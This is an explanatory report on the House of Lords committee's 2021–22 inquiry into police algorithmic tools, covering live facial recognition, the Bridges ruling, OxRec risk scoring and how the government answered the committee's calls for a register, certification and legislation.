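# Police evidence to the House of Lords on algorithmic tools, and the committee's campaign for legislation

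## What did the Lords committee examine, and who is responsible for police technology?

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, investigated algorithmic tools in the justice system in 2021 and 2022. These tools are software that matches, scores, sorts or predicts from data to support a decision, for example by picking a wanted person's face out of a crowd or estimating how likely a suspect is to offend again. National police bodies gave evidence. In March 2022 the committee published its findings as *Technology rules? The advent of new technologies in the justice system* and asked for new legislation, which ministers declined to bring forward. Members kept pressing, chiefly over facial recognition, and in November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics,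 facial recognition* (2026) that it intends to introduce a statutory framework.

### The inquiry

The committee was formed in April 2021, and this inquiry was its first major piece of work. Its chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Hamwee, admitted in the later debate, the House of Lords' *Technology Rules* (2022), that members knew little about new technologies when they began. They opened the inquiry on 26 May 2021, according to UK Parliament's *New technologies and the application of the law*. On 22 June they questioned three academics to help decide what to examine. Hamwee asked which tools the police were using and how widely. According to the transcript in the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), Carole McCartney, a professor of law and criminal justice at Northumbria University, could not say and doubted that any witness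 could give a comprehensive answer.

On 22 July the committee sent a call for written evidence to more than 300 potentially interested parties. It received 55 submissions and heard 20 witnesses, according to its 2022 report. Its specialist adviser was Marion Oswald, a legal academic at Northumbria University who had already surveyed the field with a colleague. Members also sat in on a meeting of the West Midlands ethics committee, which reviews that police force's data projects.

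The Justice and Home Affairs Committee examined tools that help to discover, deter, rehabilitate or punish people who break the law in England and Wales, according to its *Technology used in the justice system is outpacing scrutiny and regulation*. This included tools used by prisons, courts and immigration officials as well as the police. The committee heard, for instance, about a Home Office algorithm that flags possible sham marriages. In its call for evidence, summarised in SCL's *New technologies in law enforcement* (2021), the committee asked whether the tools produce reliable results, whether the people using them understand them, and who should be accountable for them.

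A select committee can take evidence and make recommendations, and by convention the government replies in writing. It cannot require a minister to legislate or a chief constable to stop using a system. The UK Government replied on 23 June 2022 with *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* (2022). Hamwee wrote back to the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, in July, and peers debated the committee's report on 28 November on a non-binding motion to "take note" of it.

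### What the tools do

*The rapid deployment of new technologies*, a passage of the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's report, describes Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). HART uses machine learning (software that derives its rules from past examples) to predict how likely a person is to commit a violent or non-violent offence in the next two years. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, told the committee about a weakness common in predictive policing. Nobody has a record of all crime, so developers often use arrests as a stand-in. A model trained on arrests learns where and whom the police have arrested, and if officers arrested some groups out of proportion to their offending, its predictions will be skewed in the same way.

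Paul Taylor, chief scientific adviser to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), gave the example of Lancashire Voice, demand-management software that helps Lancashire's police understand the demand on them. In the November session of the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), Taylor suggested that back-room systems like this might face fewer restrictions than tools that guide an officer's action against a person, such as face-matching tools. The legal argument centred on one face-matching tool, NeoFace Watch, a commercial product that South Wales Police used for live facial recognition (LFR).

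### Who decides

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, and each buys most of its own technology. The chief constable, who runs the force, decides whether to buy and use a tool, and the law protects the chief constable's discretion over operations. An elected police and crime commissioner (PCC) sets the force's priorities in a police and crime plan and holds the chief constable to account for the results. David Tucker of the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that accountability applies when a force buys a tool, when it chooses the circumstances in which to use it, and each time it uses it. When Baroness Primarolo objected that 43 separate structures of accountability would not work clearly for someone whose rights the police had infringed, Tucker said he would "sidestep" that part of the question,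 and she told him she would rather he did not.

This decision is local, but several national bodies have related roles. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which dates from 2015, is the chief constables' own organisation. Its *Policing for the Future* (2017) describes its job as coordinating operational policing at national level. In 2021 it had eleven coordination committees, and many technologies each had a national lead. The Police Digital Service supports shared digital work and helped the NPCC and the commissioners' association write a national digital strategy for 2025 to 2030, according to the NPCC's *Better investing in science and technology would free up 15 million hours*. The College of Policing turns legislation and court rulings into working guidance.

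None of these can order a force to adopt or drop a tool. A chief constable can ignore the NPCC without breaking any rule, because the council can influence its members but not command them. Rick Muir, a policing researcher, told a parliamentary committee, in evidence quoted on the UK Parliament website, that national programmes needed "unanimity between all the chief constables and all the PCCs", and suggested some form of voting to produce binding decisions. Even statutory codes of practice bind forces only loosely. Chief officers must "have regard to" them, which means they must consider the codes and be able to defend any departure from them.

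Bodies outside the police have firmer powers. The Information Commissioner can enforce data protection law against a police force. The Home Office pays for some development, including the facial recognition work in South Wales, and proposes legislation. Kit Malthouse, then policing minister, told the committee in January 2022 that the department's job was to set the legislative framework and adjust it through Parliament. In the same evidence, published on the UK Parliament website, he conceded that oversight had grown up piecemeal and was "a bush more than a tree". The committee later counted more than 30 bodies and programmes with some role in oversight, The Stack reported.

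The government plans to abolish PCCs in 2028 and pass their powers to regional mayors or boards of council leaders, according to the Teesdale Mercury's *Claims county will lose out if police reforms go ahead* (2026). The government has also proposed merging forces. Mansfield (2026) pointed out in *Could UK policing reforms provide a roadmap to devolved policing in Wales?* that Wales will need a new arrangement of its own.

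### How live facial recognition works

LFR compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. The judges in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) set out the process as South Wales Police ran it:

1. Officers compile a watchlist for the deployment, mainly from custody photographs. The software converts each face into a biometric template, a set of numbers that describes its features.
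2. A camera on a van or pole films everyone who comes within range.
3. The software finds the faces in the footage, isolates them and makes a template of each.
4. It compares each new template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. A higher score means that the two images are more likely to show the same person.
5. If a score reaches a preset threshold, the system alerts its operator.
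6. The operator, a police officer, looks at the two images. If they do not seem to match, nothing further happens. If they do, officers nearby may speak to the person, and may search or arrest them where they have the legal power.

A low threshold produces more false positives, in which the system matches a passer-by to somebody else's picture, while a high one misses more wanted people. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police change it, so the police partly decide the balance between the two kinds of error.

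South Wales Police deployed the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The force's procedures allowed at most one false alert in 1,000. If that means one per 1,000 faces scanned, which is the natural reading, the force could have generated 500 false alerts within that limit. The share of alerts that are false is usually much higher than the share of faces that trigger a false alert. In Queen Street, Cardiff, on 21 December 2017, the system produced ten possible matches, of which two were false. The eight true matches led to two arrests.

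If a person matched nobody, the system immediately deleted their template, and no officer saw it. If an image triggered an alert, the force kept it for up to 24 hours. It kept ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was in Queen Street that day. He said he had come within ten feet of the police van before he knew what it was doing. That day's watchlists held 919 entries, more than the 400 to 800 that the court gave as the normal range. They covered one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. In March 2018 Bridges encountered the cameras again, at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He was not on any watchlist. The force could not check whether its system had processed his face, but for practical reasons it accepted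 that it had recorded his image.

Bridges sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty. The case was the first in the world about police use of facial recognition, according to 5 Essex's *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition* (2020). The Divisional Court dismissed the claim in September 2019. On 11 August 2020 three appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision on three of the five grounds.

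The most important ground concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. A public authority may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law". This means that published rules must let people foresee how officials will use a power, and must keep its use from depending on the will of whoever holds it. South Wales Police relied on the Data Protection Act 2018, the Home Secretary's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and its own local policies. The judges found that these, taken together, left individual officers with discretion over whom they could put on a watchlist and where they could deploy the cameras. One policy document allowed for people "where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had used the system at all types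 of event, which described its practice without limiting it.

The Court of Appeal accepted that officers may watch and photograph people in public, as they always have, but thought LFR was different. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* put the case for treating the two alike: if the police could post scores of officers with photographic memories at a public gathering, they should be able to use a computer to do the job more cheaply. The court distinguished LFR because it was new and automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people, the vast majority of whom were of no interest to the police. The law has to be more precise when the method is more intrusive.

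Bridges also won on two points about how the force had prepared. The force's data protection impact assessment, which the 2018 Act requires, wrongly assumed that there was no Article 8 problem. It had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, as its equality duty required. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the judges held that the force had a duty to enquire. Having an officer check each match did not satisfy that duty, because people misidentify faces too.

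He lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and held that a negligible effect does not gain weight just because many other people experience it too. The ruling therefore gave little help to opponents of LFR who object mainly to its scale.

The judgment leaves open whether the police needed a new Act of Parliament, and either side can quote from it. Both parties agreed that the police already had the power to use LFR at common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions. The court accepted that the rules governing a power need not be in statute, and that a force's published policy can count as "law" for this purpose. It declined to say whether the missing rules belonged in a national code or in each force's own documents, though it thought some consistency between forces would be prudent. On that reading, a force could continue using LFR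 once it had written a tighter policy. But the judges stressed that they were ruling on local deployments by one force. They refused to consider use across the country, or a hypothetical future in which the police connected LFR to CCTV cameras nationwide.

South Wales Police did not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary, so the Supreme Court did not rule on the matter. The Information Commissioner's Office said in its statement on the ruling (ICO, 2020) that public confidence required "a clear legal framework" and called the judgment a useful step towards one. Parliament had passed no statute specifically on police facial recognition when the committee opened its inquiry nine months after the ruling.

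## What did the police tell the committee?

Four witnesses, none of them a chief constable, spoke to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee for the national police bodies and the commissioners on 23 November 2021. Paul Taylor, a professor of psychology at Lancaster University who had become policing's first Chief Scientific Adviser that May, represented the NPCC. David Tucker headed work on crime and criminal justice at the College of Policing. Alun Michael of South Wales and Darryl Preston of Cambridgeshire and Peterborough were elected commissioners who jointly led on data and bioethics for the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC). All four said that responsibility for a tool lies with the chief constable who uses it.

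The committee also received written evidence from the Metropolitan Police and Avon and Somerset Police, and a joint submission from the APCC, the NPCC and the Police Digital Service. It had questioned David Lewis, a former deputy chief constable of Dorset and former ethics lead at the NPCC, on 19 October. Lewis was retired and spoke more freely than the others.

### Human control

Baroness Chakrabarti reminded the witnesses of the Home Secretary's assurance that "decisions about people will always be made by people", and asked how they made sure of it. Taylor thought this was "almost entirely the case". He said that algorithms supported officers' decisions and did not replace them, and that he wanted to see any evidence the committee had to the contrary.

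He described three checks. He said all forces had ethics committees, and several, including the Metropolitan Police and West Midlands, had set up committees specifically for new technologies. When a force first deploys a tool, staff compare its answers with those from the existing method during a period of "manual checking". Regular reviews follow, which include sampling the results.

Manual checking can catch new kinds of error in a tool, but it is less useful against faults learned from the training data, because the output of a model trained on skewed arrest records will tend to match the police practice that produced them. Hamwee asked how many forces had an ethics committee that concentrated on technology, and no witness gave her a number.

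Chakrabarti noticed that Taylor had said "human in the loop" and not "human in control". An officer who approves whatever the software proposes is in the loop, but it is doubtful whether that officer is deciding anything. Tucker replied that airport gates let people through with no human involved, and that a person normally comes in when someone may have to intervene. Michael, whose force was sued in the Bridges case, pointed to the officer who checks each LFR match. These answers describe the procedure correctly, but they do not show how often officers overrule the software. Taylor later said he would want to raise the risk of over-reliance on technology with chief constables.

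### Accountability

Baroness Primarolo asked who is accountable when somebody misuses a tool or its design is biased. Taylor said that the chief constable is accountable, working with the police and crime commissioner. He saw his own job as ensuring that chiefs understood the risks first, including the rate of false alarms. He also wanted police science to be open to checking. Researchers would register their analyses in advance, so that they could not adjust the method to suit the result, and would publish their findings and, where possible, their data.

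Primarolo then asked Preston what a person could do if faulty facial recognition had infringed their rights. Preston pointed to the ordinary complaints procedure and, ultimately, the courts. That is a real remedy for someone who knows what has happened, but many people would not know, since they cannot see their own risk scores.

Primarolo's exchange with Michael was the sharpest of the session. She had already objected that 43 separate structures gave no clear line of accountability. Michael said he would worry more about central direction than about the existing system, in which commissioners and chief constables challenge one another. Primarolo told him that collaboration was "no substitute for clear lines of accountability". He answered that the lines were clear and local, and that she would find them opaque only if she wanted a centrally controlled police force. She said she wanted common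 principles.

Michael and Primarolo both had a point, because they were discussing different things. Michael was explaining who answers for a decision within one force, which is fairly clear. Primarolo was asking whether people in Cardiff and Cambridge could expect the same standard, and nothing Michael said gave an assurance that they could.

Lewis had been closer to her view a month earlier. He told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that there was "very little coordination" among forces, and that in his personal opinion the arrival of PCCs had made matters worse, because each PCC controls a force's money. He knew of contracts that had grown out of personal relationships between officers and suppliers. He had also taken part in purchases where the product did not yet exist and the supplier had only a few screenshots to show. He favoured more central buying, through a policing body subject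 to independent scrutiny. He thought the Home Office should not do the buying, because it would be spending forces' money without being accountable to them.

Lewis also said that the NPCC had agreed at the end of 2020 to catalogue the technology that forces use, particularly algorithms, and to keep the catalogue up to date. He had recommended this himself, and the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, had done so before him. He called the work a "massive task" and suggested starting with the most controversial algorithms. So the police had accepted the idea of a register, at least for their own use, more than a year before the committee reported.

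### Training and guidance

When Chakrabarti asked what training was compulsory for officers who use these tools, Preston mentioned a stop-and-search course for recruits and left the rest to his colleagues. She pointed out that the law sets detailed rules for stop and search but not for new technologies. Tucker conceded that there is "very little mandatory training in policing". There are national courses for national systems such as the Police National Computer, but forces buy most other technology locally, and the College could not provide training for all of it.

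Tucker thought that knowing which buttons to press mattered less than the principles behind a tool's use: human rights, legality, and openness to the public. Those principles run through everything an officer learns, from recruitment to the senior command course. Hamwee was not satisfied, and said she would have thought an officer needed technical training to question what a system produced. She seems right, because an officer may understand that an intrusion has to be proportionate and still not know how often a particular tool is wrong. Taylor said that most products come with a training package, so officers often learn about a tool from the company that sold it.

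The College was about to publish authorised professional practice, its official national guidance to forces, on LFR. Tucker said it would follow the stages of accountability he had already described, from buying a system to deciding to stop a particular person. An alert alone would not justify a search, and the officer would still need reasonable grounds.

Hamwee asked why this guidance was coming only now. Tucker said it was a response to Bridges, in which the Court of Appeal had found a gap in policy. He added that the College generally had to wait for "a moment of maturity", or it would be writing guidance on something still changing. Lord Ricketts objected that by then people's rights had already been infringed. South Wales Police had first deployed LFR four and a half years before this session. Tucker accepted that Ricketts had a fair point but repeated his argument about maturity.

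That argument works for some things, such as the threshold at which a system should raise an alert, where the right answer may change with each version of the software. It does not work well for the gaps the court had found over watchlists and locations, which the College could have addressed in 2017. Lewis gave the committee a similar example about mobile phone searches. The police had enormous powers to download people's data, and for quite some time the rules did not keep up. The College had only recently issued guidance on that too.

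### Testing

Baroness Shackleton asked whether the police gave their tools a regular "MOT", the roadworthiness test that British cars must pass. Michael and Preston said they questioned their forces at regular meetings. Taylor described a new science advisory council, which could call in a technology to examine it, and a pool of more than 400 experts beneath the council.

He then made probably the most important admission of the day, which was that knowing for certain what these tools are and are not doing "requires a level of resource that we simply do not ...". Making suppliers responsible for the tests would not necessarily solve the problem, he said, because the cost might drive them out of the market. Chief constables and PCCs were therefore only "partially informed". This considerably weakens the earlier answers on accountability, which all relied on a chief constable weighing the risks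 and deciding.

The Metropolitan Police Service's *Written evidence (NTL0031)*, dated 5 September 2021, describes the difficulty in more detail. Suppliers withhold information on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Forces struggle to find suitable data, especially for tests in real conditions, where people are less cooperative than trial volunteers. Forces also cannot be sure what counts as the "reasonable steps" that equality law requires of them, because there is so little precedent. The Met, by far the country's largest force, found all this hard, expected smaller forces to find it harder, and asked for help from experts in government and elsewhere. It also said that the most effective algorithms can be difficult to explain. Lewis was stricter on this point, saying that the police should not buy a "black box" whose workings they could not understand, and that vetted independent experts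 could examine a product in confidence if the supplier had trade secrets to protect.

Lord Blunkett, a former Home Secretary, asked how 43 chief constables and their police and crime commissioners could judge a tool if nobody at the centre had the capacity to "kitemark" it, or certify that it met a standard. He asked "Where the hell are we on this?" after recalling that he had heard of companies in California giving local police free trials of products that the police then found hard to remove.

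Taylor replied that authorised professional practice was "probably close to a kitemark" for mature technologies, while for newer ones the police relied on expert opinion. But guidance on how to use a type of technology does not establish that a particular product works. As the LFR case had shown, guidance also arrives late, when forces may have been using the product for years. Preston admitted that policing "has not always been the most intelligent customer" and hoped that national buying bodies would improve matters. The committee later took up Blunkett's idea when it proposed certification.

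Lord Dholakia raised the issue of bias, asking why communities that had been in conflict with the police over stop and search for decades should trust tools built on police data. Michael said it was unacceptable for a force to make predictions from data in a way that was "biased and a misapplication". Taylor thought some bias would always remain, because even deciding to concentrate on burglary takes resources away from fraud, which different people commit. Tucker referred to the equality and data protection assessments that forces must carry out, but none of the three said how much bias would be acceptable.

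### False positives and OxRec

Ricketts asked what standard the police applied to tools with a high rate of false positives. Taylor said he could not give a single limit. Using his earlier distinction, he described a very low tolerance in "front stage" work, meaning operations and investigations, and perhaps a higher one "backstage", for example in forecasting demand. A bad forecast may put too many staff on a shift, whereas a bad match may lead officers to stop an innocent person. The distinction is sensible, but the two kinds of use can overlap, because a forecast used to decide where officers patrol also affects whom they stop.

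Ricketts then asked about the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), which uses facts such as age, previous violence, employment and drug use to estimate how likely a person leaving prison is to reoffend violently. He understood that the College was evaluating it and that reports had put its false positive rate at 40%, and he asked whether such a rate could ever be tolerable. Tucker did not know of the case and offered to find out. He said that too many false positives would waste resources, because "when you have everything looking like high risk, nothing is high risk", and that in general the police should accept fewer of them where someone's liberty was at stake.

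Neither man said what the 40% was a percentage of, which matters a great deal. In statistics, a false positive rate is normally the share of people flagged among those who will not reoffend, but a listener could easily take it to mean the share of flags that are wrong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 will reoffend violently. The tool flags 70 of them and 40% of the other 900.

| Hypothetical group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
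|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend violently | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Will not | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

Of the 430 flags, 360 (84%) are wrong. If the 40% figure were the share of flags that are wrong, there would be only about 47 wrong flags alongside the same 70 correct ones.

Ricketts did not name the reports he had in mind. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) had already tested OxRec on more than 15,000 offenders in the Netherlands. The first English results came out after the session, in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley Police area. The study uses the normal statistical definition of a false positive rate, and its figures work out at 41% over one year and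 46% over two. These rates are close enough to the number Ricketts quoted to suggest that he was using the same measure.

Violent reoffending was far more common in that group, however, than in the hypothetical one, at 31% within a year and 43% within two, so a flag was much more likely to be right. About 55% of the flags were wrong at one year and 44% at two, compared with 84% in the example. To judge how far to trust a flag, an officer therefore needs to know how common reoffending is among the people scored, as well as the false positive rate.

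There are two reasons to be cautious about the English figures. Beaudry and colleagues counted a person as having reoffended if the police merely suspected them of a violent offence, so the results partly reflect whom the police suspect. The tool, built on Swedish data, also put the risk far too low at first, and the researchers had to recalibrate it.

Much like Taylor, they said such a rate can be tolerable if the consequences do no harm, as when someone is offered extra treatment. But they also suggested using OxRec to pick out people for more intensive supervision, which is harder to call harmless. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the tool on people released from prisons in England between 2008 and 2021.

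Some police scoring was already on a much larger scale. The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that Avon and Somerset Police gave a risk score from 1 to 100 to every known offender in its area, around 250,000 people. The score used criminal history, with extra weight for violence, and a range of other data. At that scale, even a low false positive rate would produce thousands of mistaken flags.

### Did the police want a new law?

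The police evidence was divided on legislation. The Metropolitan Police Service opposed any rule that would make forces wait for Parliament to authorise each technology. It argued that developers cannot know early on whether a tool will work or what safeguards it will need. It also said that, under such a rule, a force that knew of a threat to someone's life might be unable to use a tool that could help, and criminals would learn which methods the police lacked. The Met preferred to rely on its common law powers and its own published policies, together with a new code of practice covering broad types of technology, such as artificial intelligence and biometrics.

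These are good objections to a statute that approves tools one at a time, but they are much weaker against one that sets general conditions, such as independent testing, and leaves the choice of tools to the police. The Met also cited Bridges as a decision that had "empowered policing to use the technology", without mentioning that South Wales Police had lost the case. To show public support, it quoted a 2019 survey for the Information Commissioner, in which 82% of respondents found police use of LFR acceptable, compared with 38% for use by retailers.

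Lewis was more willing to accept outside control. Chakrabarti compared the market to the Wild West, with the police as sheriffs, and asked why algorithms should not be subject to "hard law" as police powers are. Lewis, who called himself "a retired sheriff", said he would prefer regulation based on legislation, because a regulator could keep up with technology better than Parliament. He also wanted fewer regulators, because the existing ones overlapped and confused police forces.

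The clearest request for a statute came from the national bodies. In a joint submission, the APCC, the NPCC and the Police Digital Service called on the government to find out what the public would accept and to "legislate so that policing has a clearer basis" for its decisions about deployment. Hamwee read out this sentence at the end of the November session and asked Michael, the APCC's vice-chair, to explain.

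Michael said that the law should establish values and principles, and that it needed a "values-based, rather than a rules-based" approach. Prescribing everything in rules was "a recipe for things going wrong". Hamwee then asked whether more legislation was needed or whether existing law and court decisions would be enough. Michael replied, "I agree with that," without making clear which option he meant, but he added that in his 25 years as a legislator he had seen a lot of well-intentioned legislation get in the way.

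This could be consistent with the submission, since a short statute of principles would still be a statute, but it would hardly provide the clearer basis that the three bodies had asked for. Forces already had principles in the Human Rights Act, and those had not been enough in Bridges. Hamwee did not put the question to Taylor, so the written sentence is the only evidence of the NPCC's position on this point.

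She asked the witnesses to send specific examples of how principles should apply. Blunkett said that they had probably "missed the boat" on the policing bill then going through Parliament. Hamwee said she had tried to raise the matter in the House the night before, but that it had been too late to stir much enthusiasm.

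## What did the committee recommend, and how has each proposal fared?

The committee published *Technology rules?* on 30 March 2022, four months after questioning the police bodies. Its members agreed the report unanimously. Baroness Sanderson of Welton, a Conservative member who once worked at the Home Office, told the House of Lords that the committee was mainly asking for a central register, kitemark certification, mandatory training and better oversight.

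The government rejected the main proposals in June. In her reply, *Letter dated 6 July 2022 from Baroness Hamwee* (2022), Hamwee said the committee was "disheartened", which she later told peers was the best word she could courteously find. Sanderson had not expected ministers to dismiss the committee so firmly. She particularly objected to their using the Child Abuse Image Database as an example. She did not doubt the value of the database, which had cut the time to review 10,000 images from up to three days to an hour. But the Home Office had helped to build it, and it went to every force only after a pilot. By contrast, the 43 forces buy most of their tools individually from suppliers, so the example, if anything, supported the committee's approach.

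### A compulsory register

The committee argued that without a register, it is virtually impossible to find out where and how the police use particular algorithms. UKAuthority's *Lords committee calls for better oversight of AI in justice system* listed those who lack this information: Parliament, the media, academics and anyone on whom the police use a tool.

The government already had a suitable template in the Algorithmic Transparency Standard (now the ATRS), but in 2022 it was a voluntary pilot. The committee wanted entries to be compulsory for every advanced algorithm used in applying the law that affects individuals, even indirectly. According to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*, the committee also wanted penalties for missing entries and an easy-to-use format. It was more tentative about a "duty of candour", an obligation to be open that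 is more familiar in the health service, and asked ministers to consider how much openness to require of the police.

Malthouse had told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in January 2022, before it reported, that any good chief constable would see that openness builds trust. He said a law would have to prescribe what form openness took and might stifle innovation, and a register could conflict with suppliers' rights over their technology. But he accepted that a defendant's right to test a tool in court should override commercial secrecy.

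Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister who answered the November debate, told the House of Lords that transparency was "not optional" but the government would not set specific rules for it. He feared that rules would turn transparency into a tick-box exercise and could restrict what the public learned. The first fear is reasonable, but the second is harder to follow because a minimum requirement does not stop a force from publishing more.

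Some police forces were interested in the standard. Hamwee said Thames Valley Police was involved with it and that there was a wish to use it to share information about what works. A register could therefore help a force avoid buying a product that another force has already found inadequate.

In 2024 the government made the standard a requirement for central departments, but not for the police. When peers debated extending it to police forces on 22 January 2026, ministers resisted, arguing that the records were too technical for the public and could expose police tactics. The committee had anticipated the first objection when it asked for a user-friendly format. The second is more serious, since a detailed record might help a suspect avoid detection. Ministers could address it by letting forces withhold sensitive details.

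The government's policing white paper of January 2026 announced a similar public registry of the AI that forces deploy, to be run by PoliceAI, a new national centre. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the planned contents: what each tool does, why the police use it, what risks they have identified and how they reduce them. The registry would provide much of what the committee asked for, with two important differences.

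One concern is how much could be withheld, because the factsheet expects disclosure to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch's *England and Wales* pointed out that these could cover commercial interests as well as investigations and national security. Commercial confidentiality had prevented the committee from seeing any contract between a force and a supplier.

The other is compulsion. The government "expects" all chief constables to complete the registry and "will act" if they do not, but the factsheet does not specify how or mention any penalty.

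Ministers promised a first version by autumn 2026, in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the announcement of the centre's launch on 10 June. It is unclear whether they met that deadline.

The academic Probable Futures project has compiled its own list of 70 uses of AI across policing, prosecution, prisons and probation. Statewatch reported that 27 of the tools were in active use and another 27 had been through trials, while the rest were experiments or had an unknown status. The true total is probably higher. According to Northumbria University's *AI police mapping*, this was the first systematic attempt to gather the information in one place. The researchers recommended mandatory transparency and public registries. The committee had made much the same request four years earlier, but outsiders still had to compile the information themselves.

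### Certification before use

AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system* (2022) reported that the committee wanted a new national body to evaluate and certify each product before the police deployed it. The body would set minimum scientific standards for qualities such as accuracy, reliability and performance in the setting where officers would use the tool. Forces would then choose certified products to suit local needs, but would still have to decide whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate. Baroness Primarolo compared the proposed body to NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service.

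The case for this proposal began with evidence about how suppliers sold their products. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, told the committee that suppliers' claims for machine-learning products were often unproven or not independently verified. One developer described salespeople who "shout a number that they do not understand".

Malthouse worried that certification would be slow. He said that if every tool needed approval, requests to try things would arrive daily and forces might stop experimenting. He wanted to let forces try products and drop the ones that proved useless. But he also told the committee that speed cameras already came to him for certification and that weapons technology was tested before forces acquired it. He expected other tools to go through similar checks as they matured.

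The disagreement was mostly about timing. A rule could allow supervised trials without a certificate and require one before routine use, which would meet much of Malthouse's concern. But someone would have to decide when a trial had ended, and forces have an incentive to prolong it. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition for two years while it was still officially a pilot. Leaving forces to find out for themselves whether a tool works can also be slow or expensive. Malthouse himself cited Greater Manchester Police, which had bought an internal software system that became "a terrible problem and a headache".

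Sharpe made a better objection, that a kitemark can create false confidence. Suppliers might design products to pass the test, and forces might rely on the certificate instead of their own judgement. A certificate also covers only the product and conditions tested. For example, to reassure peers about bias, Sharpe said that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found almost none in the algorithm that South Wales Police and the Met used. He also said that all forces used facial recognition retrospectively, to identify people in images they already held. The American result gave no assurance about other software that forces used for this.

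In December 2025 the Home Office disclosed that one such system was biased. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had tested the software that searches for faces in the Police National Database, which holds records shared by all forces. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often the software proposes a match for someone who is not in the database. It found the following rates at a low threshold setting.

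| Person in the image | False positive identification rate | Wrong results per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The software's error rate for black people was more than 130 times the rate for white people, and black women accounted for most of the errors among black people. An officer is supposed to examine each match the software suggests, so these figures do not show how many people the police wrongly questioned or arrested. A higher threshold reduces the disparity.

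The APCC said it knew of no individual case in which the fault had done harm, but attributed this more to "luck" than to design. It complained that people had known of the failures for some time without telling the communities affected or leading figures in policing. The Guardian reported the same month that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC had ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

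Testing before use should catch this sort of fault, since a laboratory can measure it before it leads to a wrongful arrest. But later events suggest that testing is not enough. Police leaders had the result and took the obvious precaution, then dropped it because it was inconvenient. The committee's proposal would have given the decision to an independent body, and its register might have revealed the problem sooner. The software was part of a national system, so central purchasing alone would not have prevented the problem.

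PoliceAI now does part of what the committee wanted. Its laboratory will test commercial and open-source models under British policing conditions. According to *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, products that meet its "strict standards" will become available to every force. This looks quite like a kitemark, but a chief constable can still buy a product without one. According to the factsheet, chief officers decide what to buy and deploy, and the centre will not judge whether it is ethical for them to use a tool.

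PoliceAI is also not independent in the way the committee wanted. It grew out of the NPCC's AI team, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*, and the College of Policing hosts it on a Home Office grant of £75 million over three years. Its remit is to speed up adoption as well as to test tools. Sir Andy Marsh, head of the College, wants it to evaluate tools rigorously and then spread them "like wildfire", Statewatch reported. The government has promised independent testing of models for accuracy and bias, but much will depend on who does the testing and whether they can publish unfavourable results.

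The next tools may also be harder to certify than face matching. About 40% of the tools Probable Futures mapped use generative AI for tasks such as summarising documents. Evdoxia Taka, a researcher working with the project, warned that such a tool might add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger, a risk that no single error rate can measure. The government plans to try evidence tools in up to ten forces during 2026–27 and extend them to all forces in 2027, which leaves little time to agree on a standard.

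The committee also wanted compulsory training for the people who use these tools. In response, Sharpe cited the College's 2022 guidance, which covers only one of the many technologies, live facial recognition (LFR). It instructs chief officers to ensure training on how to respond to an alert and on what the technology can do.

### Principles, regulations and ethics committees

The committee proposed an Act of Parliament containing general principles, with regulations made under it to set minimum standards in more detail. Non-statutory guidance could cover the rest. The government had already endorsed principles for AI, so the committee asked it to put them into statute.

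Malthouse thought the existing law was enough. Police use of technology already had to comply with the common law and what he called a "web of legislation": the Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which governs powers such as search and arrest. He doubted that anyone could design better principles for technologies that did not yet exist, and thought the alternative was a new statute for each new one. The committee intended its layered scheme to avoid the need for such repeated legislation.

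Baroness Chakrabarti described a "statutory vacuum" in which Parliament had laid down detailed rules for searching a house but not for some newer methods that could be more intrusive. She gave the example of mobile phone searches, which had deterred victims of sexual offences from going to the police. The government was only then legislating to address this.

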